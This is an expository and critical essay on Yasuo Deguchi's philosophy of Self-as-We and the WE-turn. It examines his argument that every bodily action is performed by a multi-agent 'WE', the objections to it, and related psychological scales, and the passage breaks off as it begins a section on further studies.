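# Yasuo Deguchi's Self-as-We and the WE-turn

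## What Deguchi claims and how the theory developed

Yasuo Deguchi, born in Osaka in 1962, is a professor of philosophy at Kyoto University who holds that nobody acts alone. When someone cycles to work, the cyclist pedals and steers, but the ride also requires a bicycle that stays in one piece, roads and signals and the people who maintain them, the people who invented and sold bicycles, enough oxygen, and gravity. If any of these were missing, the ride could not happen. Deguchi concludes that the cyclist is one contributor, and that the whole system of contributors, cyclist included, does the riding. He calls this system the "WE" and identifies it with the self. He argues that goodness, responsibility, rights, well-being and freedom should likewise pass from the individual to the WE.

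Each such transfer from "I" to "WE" is a "WE-turn", which is also the name of the whole philosophy. Deguchi set out the first part of it for English readers in his paper *The WE-turn of Action* (2025). He compares the turns to falling dominoes. The first is a claim about who performs an action, and the claims about thinking, the self and values follow from it with the help of further premises.

The theory is only part of Deguchi's work. In a project profile, *よりよいスマートWEを目指して* ("Towards a better smart WE"), the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), a public research funder, lists his fields as the philosophy of probability and statistics, scientific realism, the philosophy of simulation and of chaos research, Kant's and the logician Skolem's views on mathematics, and "analytic Asian philosophy", which applies the methods of analytic philosophy to Buddhist and other Asian texts.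 He still draws on the philosophy of science. His talk at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, *AI時代に人間は不要か* (2026) ("Are humans unnecessary in the age of AI?"), started from a nineteenth-century principle that every method of measurement has its own systematic error. He extended this principle to minds, arguing that human and artificial intelligence each have biases that the other can help to expose.

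### The terms

Most philosophers use "agent" to mean someone who acts intentionally, but Deguchi uses it for anything that contributes to an action, whether intentionally or only as a cause. The road mender and the air are both agents of the bicycle ride. So is a person who wants cyclists off the road, if the ride depends on something that person does. Deguchi uses the term to help explain how actions come about, and his theory doesn't depend on whether agents in this wide sense form a real category of things, which an Aristotelian may accept and a follower of Hume may reject.

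A "somatic action" is any action that involves the body, such as jogging or singing. Deguchi also includes thinking, intending and deciding, on the ground that none of them can happen without bodily processes, and this greatly broadens the theory's scope. If a somatic action always has a plural doer, then Descartes's "I think" must become "We think", and "I decide" must become "We decide".

A "multi-agent system" consists of all and only the agents necessary for a given action. They must also work together, since a working bicycle in one town and a willing rider in another cannot produce a ride. Deguchi says it is simple to decide what belongs to such a system, but later in the same paper he says that nobody can clearly draw its boundary, because there are counterexamples just outside any proposed line. Presumably he means that the rule is easy to state but hard to apply, which would make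 the two remarks compatible. He holds that the boundary exists but that human beings cannot know exactly where it is.

Deguchi calls a multi-agent system a "WE" if it includes an "I". If it doesn't, it is an impersonal "THEY", such as a process that runs with nobody taking part.

A WE in Deguchi's sense forms around one action and ends when the action ends. Its members need not know of each other or want the same thing. Many of them are not people, and some of the people are dead. In ordinary speech, "we" means a group such as a choir, whose members each existed as individuals before it formed and could leave it. Nobody joins or leaves a WE in this way, and a person passes through many of them in a day without ever being outside all of them. Deguchi compares the ordinary picture to a costume worn by a "naked I", but he thinks nothing would be left if every "we" were taken off. He also denies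 that a WE has a mind or consciousness of its own, which separates it from the group spirits of older social thought. Its members are equal only in that the action needs every one of them. Their parts in the action differ, and in cycling the cyclist's part is the central one.

"Self-as-We" is the thesis that the self is the WE. Deguchi adopts a suggestion from cognitive science that the self is whatever performs somatic actions. He has already assigned that role to the WE, so he identifies the self with it. His formula is I ∈ WE = Self, where ∈ means "is a member of". The individual is still a member of the self, but not the whole of it. In a January 2023 talk, *WEターン* ("The WE-turn"), he marked this difference in Japanese by writing the word for "I" with its Chinese character (私) when he meant the isolated individual and in the phonetic script (わたし) when he meant the member of a WE.

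### From capability to incapability

That talk was subtitled "from capability to incapability", which describes Deguchi's starting point. As he reads it, modern Western philosophy credits the individual human with the ability to reason, to communicate, to control nature and technology, and above all to act and decide independently. It bases human dignity, freedom and irreplaceability on those abilities, and holds that people ought to be self-sufficient. The statement of aims for the Smart-WE project, a research programme that Deguchi led, traces this "capable being" to Kant and finds the same picture in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

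This is a very broad generalization, and Deguchi introduces his own version with "roughly and generally speaking". He had given a more detailed account in a 2018 Kyoto lecture, *Self as We and Its Implications for Our Ways of Life*. There he contrasted the "strong self" of early modern Europe, which inherited God's role and constituted the world, with a "weak self" without substance, identity or autonomy, which has become a major topic of recent philosophy. So his real target is a norm about what persons should be, which many living philosophers have given up independently of him.

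Against this norm Deguchi puts what no human being can do. People lack many abilities that luck, training or a machine could supply. A "fundamental incapability" is one that everyone has and that no effort removes; the inability to live for ever is his first example. The theory uses two others:

1. No individual can perform a somatic action alone.
2. No individual can fully control any of the other agents whose support the action needs.

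The second thesis is the less surprising of the two. In the January 2023 talk, Deguchi supported it by noting that the best-maintained machine may still break down, that no dictator has complete command of other people, and that no civilisation completely controls its natural surroundings. But his 2025 argument uses only the first thesis, which he combines with two further premises to conclude that the WE is the doer. He reserves the second for the question of how an individual could come to experience the WE as its own self, which he postpones. Finding a tool that its owner controls perfectly would therefore not refute the 2025 argument.

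Deguchi wants incapability to serve as a new basis for human worth. The "I" cannot act alone, so it always acts within a WE. The WE also needs the "I", because a system without one would be a THEY. On this account, people are irreplaceable because of what they cannot do. The argument shows that a WE must contain some "I", but this is true by definition. It is less clear that the argument makes any particular person irreplaceable in the sense that philosophers of dignity had in mind. For example, a particular bicycle ride requires the cyclist who made it, but another cyclist could have made a similar one.

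### The East Asian sources

Deguchi names two sources for these ideas. The one that appears earlier in his writings is the "true self" of Buddhism, a central theme for Kitaro Nishida and the Kyoto School, the group of twentieth-century philosophers who formed around him. In the 2018 lecture, Deguchi described a "holistic self", derived in part from this idea, that is embodied, one with the universe, and beyond the usual oppositions, including the one between self and other. He presented the we-self as a way to redefine and revive that tradition. A summary of Kyoto University's *International Research Project on Self*, an earlier collaboration with the University of California San Diego, also gives the East Asian view of the true self as the inspiration for "self-as-we".

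Deguchi also connects incapability to an East Asian line of "holy fools", for whom foolishness is a virtue. He called his position a modern version of that line in *人〈わたし〉と人格をもったAI〈e-ひと〉が共生する〈WE社会〉へ* ("Towards a WE society where humans and AI persons live together"), slides that the joint laboratory of Hitachi and Kyoto University posted in March 2024. His list begins with the muddled fool of the *Laozi* and a passage of the *Zhuangzi* that links foolishness to the Way. It continues with the bodhisattva Never Disparaging from the Lotus Sutra, who bows to everyone he meets and is abused in return; Dongshan, a ninth-century Chinese Zen master who praised working "like a fool"; Shinran, the founder of True Pure Land Buddhism, who called himself a foolish shaveling; the Zen monk and poet Ryokan; and Kenji Miyazawa, an early twentieth-century writer whose best-known poem is a wish to become someone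 whom everybody calls a blockhead.

Deguchi takes from the fools a readiness to see something good in a lack, more than a premise for his argument. He describes foolishness as an intellectual incapability, which some people have more of than others, whereas the inability to act alone is the same for a fool and a genius. By 2025 the theory relied much less on the East Asian sources. *The WE-turn of Action* argues from bicycles, sumo wrestling and a computer scientist's 1960 essay, and the only East Asian work in its reference list is Deguchi's own companion paper. A reader can accept or reject the argument without taking any view on Buddhism.

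### The main statements

In 2018 Deguchi called the theory a thought experiment and invited his listeners to consider "we" as an indivisible unit of self. He already described the self as a multi-agent system and spoke of "entrusting" an action to the many agents involved. But he recommended the change of view on ethical grounds, expressly not for factual accuracy. He thought that people who see themselves as the independent agents of their share of an action are bound to feel alone, and that switching from "I" to "we" might heal that. The 2025 paper is much less tentative. It describes a solitary actor as a contradiction in terms and the belief that one acts alone as a mistake. Deguchi still offers the WE as a guideline for living, however, and prefers to say as little as possible about what kind of entity it is.

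The terms "incapability" and "WE-turn" appeared in print in June 2022, in a short essay in the journal *Shisō* whose title means "From incapability to the WE-turn". According to the Smart-WE project's list of his work for that year, Deguchi also took the theme to audiences including a Buddhist lecture series of the Sensō-ji temple in Tokyo, a convention of welfare volunteers in Osaka, and a robotics workshop, where he spoke against the "master-slave model" of humans and machines. In the talk of 26 January 2023, he presented a single sequence of WE-turns, covering action, self, life, well-being, responsibility, rights, society and freedom. At this stage, the theory still connected the individual to the WE through entrustment, which means handing over one's agency to others who may not do what one expects. This account of entrustment relied on the individual's inability to control those others.

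The book *AI親友論* ("AI Best Friends Theory") followed on 31 July 2023, published by Tokuma Shoten, according to the Smart-WE project. It grew out of the project's first public symposium, according to JSPS's *令和５年度 委託業務実績報告書* (the annual report for fiscal 2023). The book presented the theory to general readers, emphasizing relations between humans and AI. An English chapter, "From Incapability to WE-turn", came out the same year.

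By the time the slides were posted in March 2024, Deguchi had dropped entrustment from the derivation. He listed both incapability theses but derived the WE-turn of action from the first of them and two other premises, the same three he uses in 2025. The later argument therefore no longer depends on how much control anyone has.

Deguchi's two English papers of 2025 gave the theory its present form. Rein Raud of Tallinn University edited a special issue of a philosophy journal on Deguchi's project. The editors asked Deguchi for a statement of principles because he had published almost exclusively in Japanese until then, and he wrote *The WE-turn of Action* in response. The invited critics worked from drafts of it, so most of the English-language discussion addresses its wording. Deguchi left values and the relation between humans and AI for separate treatment. The companion paper, *The WE-turn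 of Values: Principles*, covers values in 43 pages of the Kyoto journal *Tetsugaku Kenkyū*.

Public bodies and companies have taken an interest throughout. JSPS funded the Smart-WE project with 44.1 million yen over fiscal years 2022 to 2024, according to its final report (*研究成果報告書*). The project's partners included Hitachi's laboratory at Kyoto University, the city of Echizen and the railway company Odakyu. There were plans to try out tools for reaching agreement and for bringing strangers into contact. The Kyoto Institute of Philosophy funded the 2025 paper on action.

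In 2026 Deguchi's ideas reached a study group on humans and digital technology at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry posted his slides, *人とAIのあるべき関係* ("The proper relation between humans and AI"), as document 5-2. It numbers such papers by meeting, and the secretariat's paper 5-1, *事務局資料* (2026), is dated 4 August 2026, so the slides belong to the group's fifth meeting, held that day. The group had begun work in March. *本研究会の運営について* (2026) ("On the running of this study group") sets out its brief, which looks ahead to about 2050 and includes the question of how people and digital technology should relate.

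Deguchi's subject there was "human unemployment", which he had already discussed in the 2023 book. By this he means that if machines surpass people intellectually, people may lose not only jobs but also their self-esteem, sense of being irreplaceable and reason for existing, to the extent that these depended on being the most intelligent beings on Earth. In response, he proposed from the standpoint of the WE-turn that humans and AI should relate as fellows.

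## The argument that every bodily action is done by a "we"

In *The WE-turn of Action*, Deguchi starts from three premises:

1. No individual can perform a somatic action alone.
2. The doer of a somatic action is the agent that is both necessary and sufficient for it.
3. The doer need not be conscious of doing the action.

He concludes that the doer of every somatic action is the WE, so that "I ride" should become "We ride".

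The argument also includes a step that Deguchi doesn't number. If the cyclist cannot ride alone, then the cyclist is necessary for the ride but not sufficient. Deguchi infers that the multi-agent system is both, since the ride cannot take place without the system and takes place whenever the system is there. He calls this a corollary of the incapability thesis, but it doesn't follow from the thesis alone, because even if no individual is sufficient for an action, it's possible that nothing else is either. Deguchi also has to assume that all the necessary agents together are sufficient, and that together they count as an agent. The second is a small assumption, because he uses "agent" for anything that contributes to an action, but the first is harder to defend.

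Deguchi needs the premise about consciousness because he holds that a WE has no mind. If doers had to be conscious, the other two premises would imply that the ride has no doer. The premise about consciousness doesn't help to identify the WE.

### The bicycle ride

Deguchi chose cycling because it looks at first like something a person does alone. To reach a destination safely, the cyclist needs a suitable intention and suitable movements, but also everything else on Deguchi's list, from a chain that stays on to road signals and gravity.

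Part of this list depends on how he describes the action. Traffic signals matter for a safe ride across town, but not for a child riding around a yard. The list is shorter for simpler actions, but it always has more than one item, since even someone humming in bed needs air.

One example can't establish a claim about all actions. In his 2026 slides, Deguchi says the incapability theses are too fundamental to prove from anything more basic, so examples can only illustrate them. Anyone who doubts the thesis can still test it by trying to name an action that depends on nothing outside the person, but a living body will always need something outside itself.

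If "alone" means "without depending on anything else", the bicycle example shows that nobody acts alone. Few of the individualists whom Deguchi opposes would deny that. But "alone" can also mean "without anyone or anything else doing the action too", and the example doesn't show that nobody acts alone in this sense. A hermit who chops wood depends on an axe, but is still alone in the sense that most people care about. To show that the axe is also a doer, Deguchi has to rely on his definition of a doer.

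He also doesn't discuss whether the ride needs this particular bicycle or only some bicycle, which matters because necessity is his only test for membership of the system. Suppose a cyclist has a red bicycle and a blue one, and rides the red one to work. If the red one had been missing, the cyclist would have ridden the blue one. So cycling to work that day didn't require the red bicycle, and by Deguchi's rule it wasn't part of the system that did the riding, even though the cyclist used it.

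Deguchi could answer that the action is this particular ride, which couldn't have happened on another bicycle. But if changing the bicycle makes it a different action, changing the gloves may too, and then it is hard to exclude anything from the system. His view that people cannot know exactly where a system's boundary lies doesn't help either, because nobody in this case lacks any facts. A better answer would be that the ride needs something to serve as the bicycle, and that whatever actually fills a necessary role is a member, which would include the red bicycle but not the blue one. He would then have to give up the simple rule that the members are the agents without which the action would fail.

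### Whether the whole system is enough

The same rule can make the system insufficient for the action, in a case that Deguchi doesn't consider. Suppose the cyclist rides home at night along a lane with two lamps, each bright enough to ride by. If one lamp failed, the cyclist could still ride by the light of the other, so neither lamp is necessary. A system that contains only necessary agents therefore includes neither lamp, but the cyclist needs at least one to see, so all the necessary agents together are not sufficient.

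Deguchi could count the two lamps as a single agent, since the ride would fail if both were missing. He would then need a rule about which things may form a pair. Without one, the cyclist and a passing pigeon would also count as a single agent, since the ride would fail if both were missing.

A ride also depends on certain things not happening, such as a lorry hitting the cyclist. An absence isn't an agent in any ordinary sense, so even a complete list of agents doesn't guarantee that the cyclist arrives. Deguchi partly answers this by requiring the agents to be synchronised in a way that makes cycling possible. A lorry that hits the cyclist would presumably violate this condition. But the claim becomes less informative as the condition covers more. If the system is in place only when everything has gone as a ride requires, then it's trivial that a ride takes place whenever the system is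 in place.

In 2025 Deguchi wrote that no *individual* can act alone. In his 2026 slides he extends both incapability theses to every agent involved in an action, including robots, AI and the WE itself, but soon afterwards he calls the WE the necessary and sufficient agent of every somatic action. If the WE cannot perform the action by itself, it seems to lack something and so isn't sufficient. Adding what it lacks would only produce a larger WE, which would also be incapable of performing the action by itself. No agent would ever be sufficient, so by Deguchi's definition no action would have a doer.

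He doesn't explain how the two claims fit together. Perhaps he means that a WE never acts apart from its members, as an orchestra cannot play without its players. A WE could then still be sufficient, but "alone" would have a different meaning than it does for the cyclist, who needs help from outside. The 2025 wording avoids the problem because a WE is not an individual.

Deguchi also argues that the cyclist cannot do even the pedalling alone, against an individualist who might concede that getting to work takes a whole system but insist that the pedalling is the cyclist's own. In the abstract of a talk, *"WE-Turn" of Freedom to "WE-Standard" for Ethics of AI and Robots*, he describes the members of a WE as "infinitesimal agents", none of which can perform even its own part of the action alone. According to the 2025 paper, the cyclist's part takes a nervous system, muscles and bones, as well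 as oxygen and the cyclist's biological ancestors outside the body. These make up a smaller system inside the larger one, and the muscles in turn depend on a still smaller system.

However, Deguchi says the cyclist's smaller system is not a WE, because it contains only parts of an "I" and no separate "I". He also applies the incapability thesis to all somatic actions, "partial or not", which include pedalling. Pedalling is then a somatic action whose necessary and sufficient agent is not a WE, which contradicts his general conclusion that a WE does every somatic action. He also treats the smaller system as the most basic layer of the "I". Deguchi doesn't draw this consequence, but it seems to follow from his definition of a doer that the "I" does the pedalling, although this "I" extends well beyond the skin.

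### Sumo and the definition of a doer

Deguchi finds it fairly obvious that a doer must be both necessary and sufficient for an action, and he supports this premise with a single example, a sumo bout. One wrestler is necessary, but by himself he can only give a comic performance known as "one person sumo". Two wrestlers and a spectator are sufficient, but the spectator isn't necessary. Only the two wrestlers together are both necessary and sufficient, so Deguchi concludes that the pair is the doer.

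Deguchi writes that the pair of wrestlers, and only the pair, is the multi-agent system of sumo. This works only if he takes the ring, the air and gravity for granted, because two wrestlers floating in space could not hold a bout. By the standard he applied to the cyclist, the pair isn't sufficient, and the system would have to include the clay of the ring, the people who devised the sport and the Earth. If he applied the more relaxed standard he uses for sumo to cycling, he would take the bicycle, the road and the air for granted, so the cyclist would be sufficient and "I ride" would be correct.

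Deguchi doesn't discuss the mismatch. He might reply that he simplified the bout to show what "necessary and sufficient" means. But then the example is poor evidence for his definition. People readily agree that the pair is wrestling because they ignore the ring and the Earth.

The problem is clearer in an official bout, which cannot go ahead without a referee. Even if we take the ring and the air for granted, the smallest sufficient group is two wrestlers and a referee. By Deguchi's definition, all three together are the doer, but hardly anyone would say that the referee is wrestling.

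### The individualist's reply

An individualist, who believes that individuals act, can easily explain these cases by distinguishing what makes an action possible from who does it. Arson requires oxygen, for example, but nobody thinks the oxygen helped commit it. The cyclist chose where to go, keeps adjusting the handlebars, can stop, and can explain what the trip was for, while the road can do none of these things. An individualist can therefore accept nearly everything Deguchi points out about bicycles and still reject his definition of a doer.

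The definition also assumes what is in dispute. It requires a doer to be sufficient for the action, and in Deguchi's sense no individual ever is. Nobody who thinks that individuals act would accept it without further argument. If "doer" is only a technical term, the conclusion may be true, but it doesn't contradict "I rode to work" in its ordinary meaning. If Deguchi means "doer" in the ordinary sense, he needs to give a reason to accept the definition, and the sumo example doesn't provide one.

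Deguchi comes closest to answering this objection when he discusses thinking. He writes that most people treat the media, language and the opinions of others as "mere influencers" on a single thinker, whereas he counts them as equal members of the thinker, but this restates the disagreement. He also tries to explain why the individualist picture is so tempting. The "I" is the only member of a WE that always knows it is taking part, and he thinks people confuse this special position with being the sole subject.

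Some people may well make that mistake, but an individualist can hold, as a theory and without confusing two things, that awareness and control make someone a doer. Deguchi says that the cyclist plays the central part in the ride, and whatever makes that part central could also make the cyclist the doer.

A better defence of Deguchi, which he doesn't offer himself, is that the line between causes and background conditions shifts with people's interests. Investigators usually name a faulty heater as the cause of a house fire and don't mention the oxygen, but they would name the oxygen if the fire started in a laboratory chamber that should contain none. If only our interests separate causes from conditions, it may be arbitrary to credit the ride to the cyclist and treat everything else as background.

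This defence would succeed if doing something were just causing it. But the answer to "Who is cycling?" doesn't seem to change in the same way. A road engineer and a doctor who investigate the same crash may name different causes, but they will still agree about who was riding.

### A doer without a mind

Someone who accepts the definition might still object to a doer that has no mind. People who act usually intend what they do and feel themselves doing it, or can become aware of it if they try. Deguchi calls the view that every doer must be capable of such awareness "doer-internalism". He admits that he probably can't persuade anyone who takes it as an axiom, so he tries to ease two worries he thinks lie behind it.

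The first objection is that calling a mindless thing a doer secretly credits it with a mind, as animists do when they find spirits in stones and old tools. Deguchi answers by citing J. C. R. Licklider, an American computer scientist whose 1960 essay "Man-Computer Symbiosis" treated people and computers as partners in one system. Licklider predicted that this partnership "will think as no human brain has ever thought". Deguchi points out that the thinker in this sentence is the whole system, and that Licklider didn't believe the system had a consciousness of its own. Deguchi likewise holds that nobody may attribute consciousness to a WE just because it is a doer.

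Deguchi claims only that Licklider's example shows such a view to be possible, and the example supports no more than that. People say that a company decided something without having a theory of who or what acts. Licklider was also describing a person and a machine in close partnership. A reader could accept that such a pair thinks and still see no reason to include oxygen or past inventors in the "we".

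The other worry is that "doer" will come to cover everything. If any mindless system can be a doer, then a typhoon is one, the storm it causes is a somatic action, and "action" means little more than "causal activity". Deguchi agrees that this would go too far, so he limits mindless doers to systems that necessarily include conscious beings, "and humans in particular". This rules out stones and typhoons but keeps Licklider's partnership and the WE, which always includes an "I". He leaves open whether robots and AI could take the place of the conscious member. In the 2026 slides he reworded the premise without mentioning humans, so that a doer must include at least one agent that can be aware of taking part in the action.

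Neither wording separates actions from things that merely happen to people, and Deguchi doesn't address this problem. Someone who slips on the stairs belongs to a system that also includes the stairs, the floor polish and gravity. The fall cannot happen without that person, who is aware of being part of it. The restriction would therefore allow the system to count as a doer, and the fall would be something that a WE does.

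Deguchi can reply that he is asking who performs somatic actions, and that a fall isn't one. He then needs a way to tell actions from other events. The usual test is whether the person meant to do what they did. But that would make the individual's intention decisive for whether an action took place, and Deguchi would be conceding much of the individualist view he rejects.

### What belongs in the system, and whether it needs a human

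If necessity is a poor test of membership, the work of Raimo Tuomela, a Finnish philosopher who studied how groups act, might suggest another. One contributor to the special issue on Deguchi's project draws on Tuomela's distinction between an "I-mode", in which people act as private individuals, and a "we-mode", in which they act as members of a group with shared values and rules. In an ambulance crew, for example, each member has their own role and holds back habits that would get in the way of the work.

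Tuomela had only human members in mind, but the critic extends the idea to things. A new van becomes an ambulance when someone paints it and fits the signals, much as a doctor goes on duty by putting on a white coat. Like a conscripted soldier, the van doesn't choose its role. The equipment can matter more than the people, as when a gang poses as an ambulance crew to free a friend from prison.

On this approach, something belongs to the system if the situation gives it a role and limits what it can do in that role. Empty streets at dawn help an ambulance move faster, but they need not belong to the team. The approach also handles the two bicycles better than Deguchi's rule does, because the red one has a role in the ride and the blue one doesn't, even though either would have worked.

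The critic regards this as a complement to Deguchi's theory, but it is a different test. It would probably produce a much smaller WE, because things like gravity and oxygen are never on duty. Deguchi relies on such things when he claims that a person who acts is never without a WE. Without them, he would have trouble finding a WE around someone swimming alone in the sea.

The same critic compares Deguchi with two thinkers who go further than he does. Jane Bennett spreads agency across whole assemblages of people, other living things and materials. Mercedes Valmisa counts everything any entity does as an action, so a typhoon acts, and so do the stairs when someone falls down them. Neither thinks agency requires a human member. They deny that acting requires an intention, but they don't credit stones with human-like minds, so Deguchi's worry about animism gives him no reason to reject their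 position. He objects to it because it erases the difference between actions and mere events.

The critic mostly sides with Bennett and Valmisa, and gives the example of animals that eat fruit and drop the seeds elsewhere. One can say that the tree has spread its offspring or that the animals have found a meal, and neither account is more correct. Insisting that the "we" include a human therefore favors one point of view among many. The critic also grants that this requirement lets Deguchi say that an action succeeded or failed. From a human point of view, an ambulance that arrives too late has failed, but if whatever happens just happens, nothing can succeed or fail.

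Another of the critic's examples is harder for the individualist to answer. A falconer's snap decision depends on skills that the falconer could only have acquired by working with hawks, so past hawks have some share in it. This makes it harder to say where the falconer's own contribution begins. But shaping someone's abilities doesn't obviously amount to taking part in what that person does later. A driving instructor, for example, doesn't take part in a former pupil's drive to work.

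The dispute therefore depends on what makes something a doer rather than a background condition. Valmisa can say that contributing is enough, but Deguchi can't, because he holds that a collection of necessary things is a doer only if one of its members can be aware of taking part. Gravity is necessary for both a storm and a bicycle ride, but only the ride has a doer, because the cyclist can be aware of taking part in it. If awareness determines whether there is a doer, Deguchi needs to explain why it doesn't also determine who the doer is.

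## From joint action to a plural self

Deguchi extends his argument to the mind by reasoning that nobody thinks without a working body. He thus moves from Descartes's *cogito* to *cogitamus*, "we think".

This step works only for thinking that is an action, such as working out a sum. Digestion also needs a body, but nobody performs it the way someone performs a song. Having a tune stuck in one's head is more like digestion, and Deguchi gives no reason to think that anyone, singular or plural, is performing it.

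Descartes used the singular because he was looking for something he could be sure of even while doubting that other people and physical things existed. "We think" assumes that other people exist, so it wouldn't have given him that certainty. Deguchi is asking what has to be in place for a thought to occur, which is a different question, so his answer could be right without Descartes having made a mistake.

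### What remains special about the "I"

Deciding works like thinking, so "I decide" becomes "we decide". But Deguchi still distinguishes the "I" from the other members. He calls an agent "internal" if it can be aware of taking part in an action. The "I" is always internal, and other members sometimes are too, as he notes in his 2026 slides. A friend who helps someone with a problem can often tell what that person is thinking, but may also give the crucial hint without ever knowing it.

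Deguchi's 2025 claim that the "I" always knows it is taking part is too strong, because people often worry about something for several minutes before they realise it. The weaker version in the slides, that the "I" is aware of taking part or at least can be, fits such cases.

The "I" has a second privilege, which concerns decisions. It is always present when a person makes a final choice, and Deguchi calls it the only permanent final decision-maker. Parents may shape someone's taste in houses, but they needn't be present when that person chooses one. The "I" may share the role, as when a couple settles on a house together. Deguchi thinks people confuse this permanent place at the final stage with a sole right to decide. In the slides, he redefines an autonomous person as someone who doesn't decide alone but always keeps a final say in what the WE decides. He later uses this to limit what AI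 may do.

An individualist may feel that this concedes a great deal. Someone who says "I decided to buy the house" usually means they made the final choice, not that nobody influenced it.

The claim is also false as a description of some decisions. When surgeons decide to operate on an unconscious patient, the patient has no say. In the slides, Deguchi writes that the "I" is *and should be* a final decision-maker, at least where the decision seriously matters to its body. This makes sense as a norm, and it is close to the reason hospitals ask for consent. But the argument about necessary agents doesn't establish what patients are owed, so the norm needs separate support.

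### The self as the doer

To get from joint action to a plural self, Deguchi adds one premise from cognitive science, that the self is the doer of somatic actions. If the doer is the WE, then the self must be the WE too. This argument is valid only if "doer" means the same thing in both premises, which is doubtful.

Psychologists have found that people acting alone have a sense that "I am doing this", while people acting together can have a sense that "we are doing this". In *新型コロナウイルス感染拡大下における抑うつ傾向と「われわれとしての自己」との関係* (2020) ("Depressive tendencies and Self-as-We during the spread of COVID-19"), Murata, Watanabe and Deguchi describe this research and present Self-as-We as an extension of it to actions that people normally regard as solitary. But the psychologists were studying feelings, and Deguchi's WE has none. A psychologist could agree that the self is the doer and still reject the conclusion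 that the self is a WE, because psychologists don't use "doer" to mean "whatever is necessary and sufficient for the action".

Deguchi contrasts his formula, I ∈ WE = Self, with a position he finds in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, which he writes as I = WE = Self. If the individual and the community are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other, so when a community decides to go to war, every member has decided to as well. In Deguchi's formula, the individual is only a member of the WE, and a member can want something that the whole isn't doing, or be conscious when the whole is not. This keeps the individual distinct from the group, but it also means that the person who says "I" is not identical with their own self.

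The view has other odd results. A WE lasts only as long as its action, so the cyclist has one self on the way to work and another at the desk. Two sumo wrestlers share one self during the bout, because Deguchi says the pair does the wrestling.

Deguchi deals with the problem of continuity in the 2026 slides by treating a whole human life as one very long joint action and picturing its doer as a tube. A slice through the tube is the WE of some short action, and each member is a line that runs inside the tube for as long as it contributes. The bicycle's line, for example, leaves when the cyclist gets off and starts work. Deguchi says the "I-line" is the only one that never leaves.

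By Deguchi's own test of membership, the "I" can't be the only permanent member. He lists a person's biological ancestors among the agents needed for pedalling, and nobody could do anything without having had ancestors, so their lines never leave either. He may mean that the "I" is the only permanent *internal* member, which the slides also say, but then awareness separates the "I" from the ancestors. Deguchi also defines the tube as always containing the I-line, so the individual determines which WEs belong to the same life.

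### Four layers of the "I"

If the "I" isn't the self, Deguchi needs to explain what it is. He describes it as having four layers, but allows that the WE-turn is compatible with other accounts of the "I".

The first layer is the smaller system that does the person's own part of an action, such as pedalling. Deguchi calls its plurality and vague boundary "we-ness".

The second layer is the "aching me". Deguchi thinks consciousness runs in two directions, from a subject to an object and from the object back to the subject. When someone touches a hot pan, the pain reaches them and their attention goes to the pan. He suggests that pain evolved as an alarm, and that to pull away quickly, an animal has to represent its body as a single thing with a clear boundary. He thinks squid and octopuses also have this layer, or at least an early form of it.

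The third layer is the sense of being the same "I" from one experience to the next. Deguchi separates it from the second layer because of depersonalisation-derealisation disorder. He describes patients as still feeling an "I" and a world but finding that both have lost their coherence and meaning. This is weak evidence for the separation, because people with the disorder typically feel detached from themselves, as if watching from outside, which is different from losing the sense of having existed yesterday.

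The fourth layer is the hero of a life story, who faces difficulties and presses on towards goals. Deguchi regards this character as a fiction that still matters when nobody is thinking about it. It is partly a social product. In some societies, a person "dies" and is "reborn" at initiation, and lives a different life afterwards.

The aching me seems to be a single thing with clear edges, but the subsystem underneath is many things with vague edges. Deguchi concludes that the sense of being a separate "I" is a "natural illusion", a phrase he models on Hume's "natural belief". This sense hides the plurality, but animals can't avoid having it because it helped their ancestors survive.

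However, a simplified picture can still be true. A cyclist whose hand hurts correctly learns that the hand is damaged and the handlebar isn't. The pain would be misleading only if it made the cyclist think the hand was riding by itself. Believing that one acts alone may well be a mistake, but Deguchi doesn't show that the belief comes from pain.

### The earlier version: entrustment

Deguchi used to reach the plural self by a different route. He and his co-authors set it out in *「われわれとしての自己」を評価する* ("Assessing the 'Self-as-We'"), by Watanabe, Murata and colleagues (2020):

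1. People can't act without handing over some of their agency to others, such as a bicycle or a road mender. What marks out the self is that it does the handing over.
2. A person can notice the whole system that supports an action and come to regard that system as the one that entrusts the action to its members.
3. The system then has the mark of the self, and the person becomes one of the members to whom it entrusts a part.

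On this view, "I do X" becomes "I am entrusted to do X by us", and Descartes should have written that he was entrusted to think. The new sentence describes the person as both active and passive, which the authors considered true of every person's agency. An executive and a junior employee are equally entrusted with their parts. The authors expected this idea to soften hierarchies, an outcome they called the "anarchism effect".

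Their definition makes entrustment voluntary, but they also held that nobody can avoid entrusting, and it is hard to see how something unavoidable can be voluntary. It is even harder to see how a system without a mind could entrust anyone with anything.

The 2025 version avoids both problems by relying on what is necessary and sufficient for an action. In the 2020 version, people acquired a plural self by noticing the system and seeing it in a new way, whereas in the 2025 version everyone already has one, including people who have never heard of the idea. But Deguchi no longer explains how the WE could come to feel like one's own self.

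### The Self-as-We scale

Watanabe and colleagues also studied how far people already think along these lines. Kyoto University and NTT, a Japanese telecommunications company, conducted the research jointly in fiscal year 2020. The team recruited 559 adults online and analysed the answers of 516, leaving out those who picked the same number throughout.

Respondents imagined working towards a goal in a team of five to ten people. They then rated 14 statements on a seven-point scale, including one about taking their team's success as a personal joy. Another eight statements dealt with "transcendence", such as feeling that an idea has come from somewhere beyond one's own will.

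The researchers had based two team statements on each of seven ideas from the theory: unity, solidarity, being entrusted, being active and passive at once, wholeness, having no centre, and openness. Based on people's answers, however, the statements fell into two groups, which the researchers named "we-oriented" and "I-oriented". The two statements about solidarity fell into different groups, as did the two about wholeness. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84 for the we-oriented group, 0.70 for the I-oriented group, and 0.83 for the statements about transcendence.

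People have fairly stable attitudes to teamwork and to their place in the world, and a questionnaire can measure them, but the results don't show whether the self is a WE. By Deguchi's 2025 argument, someone who disagrees with every statement on the questionnaire has a self as plural as someone who agrees with them all. The team is also an ordinary "we", which people can join and leave.

A later revision moved the scale further from the theory. Almost half of the earlier answers to the team statements had been "neither agree nor disagree", so Murata, Watanabe and colleagues reworded the statements, added two more and surveyed 1,082 people for *Measuring individual differences of Self-as-We*. They kept 13 of the 16 statements, with an alpha of 0.90. The three they dropped expressed tolerance for teammates who do little, have other motives or pursue the goal in their own way. These were arguably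 the closest to Deguchi's idea, because the members of a WE needn't share a goal.

Other studies have linked the scores to how people feel:

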